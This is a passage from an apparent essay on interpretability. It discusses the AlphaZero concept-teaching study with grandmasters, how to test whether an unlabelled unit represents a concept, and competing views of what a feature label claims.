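at every step *t*, where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations along the preferred and the worse line. The direction thus stands for something that AlphaZero's choice has more of. (To find things that AlphaZero avoids, they reversed the inequality.)

Many directions satisfy such conditions, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the rest.

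Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
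| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, however, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which makes the average gain less certain than reported.

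Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. They controlled for this kind of general learning in the weaker AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but they had no such control for the grandmasters.

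The researchers also tried to put the concepts into words. They described one as using tactical ideas against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, but said this description might be incomplete. They noted that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble existing ones, so a truly new one may need its own term.

### A new concept or no concept at all

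A unit that nobody can describe may stand for a concept without a name, or it may have no coherent role. The chess study suggests a way to investigate. Researchers could show people examples that do and don't activate the unit, without offering any label, and ask them which new examples would activate it. If people are much more accurate than they are for random directions in the same layer, the unit follows a pattern they can learn.

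This would not show that the pattern is a single concept, because people could also learn to pick out "dice or poetry". To test that, researchers would have to compare the circuits that make the unit fire on different inputs, as Tigges and colleagues do. A shared circuit would be good evidence that the unit represents one concept without a name, while finding separate circuits for dice and poetry would be evidence against this.

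Failure to learn is harder to interpret. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn new chess concepts. If even experts can't learn a unit's pattern, the pattern may be too difficult for people, or there may be nothing to learn. Training another network on the same examples could help distinguish these possibilities, since a network might learn a regularity that people miss.

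### What a label claims

Researchers who use the same labels can disagree about what the labels mean. One view is that each unit or feature stands for something definite, and that better vocabularies come closer to naming it. Freiesleben names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the idea that single units store separate concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also leans toward the view that features are definite when it asks whether it would be a problem if a method found combinations of the "true" features, though the quotation marks around "true" suggest some caution.

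The change from "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" to "vertical rails" shows the appeal of this view. The new label is simpler and yields predictions about objects that the old one doesn't mention. If those predictions keep succeeding, the easiest explanation is that the label has come closer to what the unit detects. But different vocabularies may not converge on one answer. Barez and colleagues point out that several explanations can remain consistent with all the available observations, and Harding's correlated properties may mean that there is no single right answer.

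Another view is that a label is correct only relative to a vocabulary and a purpose. Barez and colleagues write that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" reflects human choices that may be subjective. Harding's account partly supports this view, since it treats representation as relative to a task and the threshold for it as dependent on what one wants to explain. The "John" neuron is a good example, because its label works for steering but not for detection.

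Even when the purpose and the vocabulary are fixed, a label such as "basketball" can still be wrong. But *Representation in large language models* argues that a general account of representation should not depend on a task, though this dependence is a minor fault given Harding's practical aims. The dependence is also a problem for someone who monitors a model for dangerous behavior. They need labels that hold in situations nobody planned for, and a label that is correct only for a known task may not hold in them.

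The most cautious view treats a label as a summary written for people, not a claim about what the unit represents. Harding describes, but does not accept, a position of this kind, which holds that the impression that models represent language is misleading. If so, we could explain a network by its arithmetic or by its inputs and outputs, but not by concepts in between. Freiesleben reports that he and others have argued that networks represent only conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each answer is given the input. One argument for the cautious view is that the weights and activations already determine everything a network does, so a label adds no further cause.

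But if a label only summarizes the examples that produced it, it is hard to explain why some labels work so well beyond those examples. The label "airplane" came from scene photographs, yet the unit that received it also separated airplanes from other things in ImageNet. People also usually want more than a summary. Harding's example of BERT and "waltzes" explains a mistake by how the model represented the word, and that explanation needs a claim about content. A clinician who relies on the label "lung opacity" needs such a claim too, because the label also has to be right about the next patient's X-ray.
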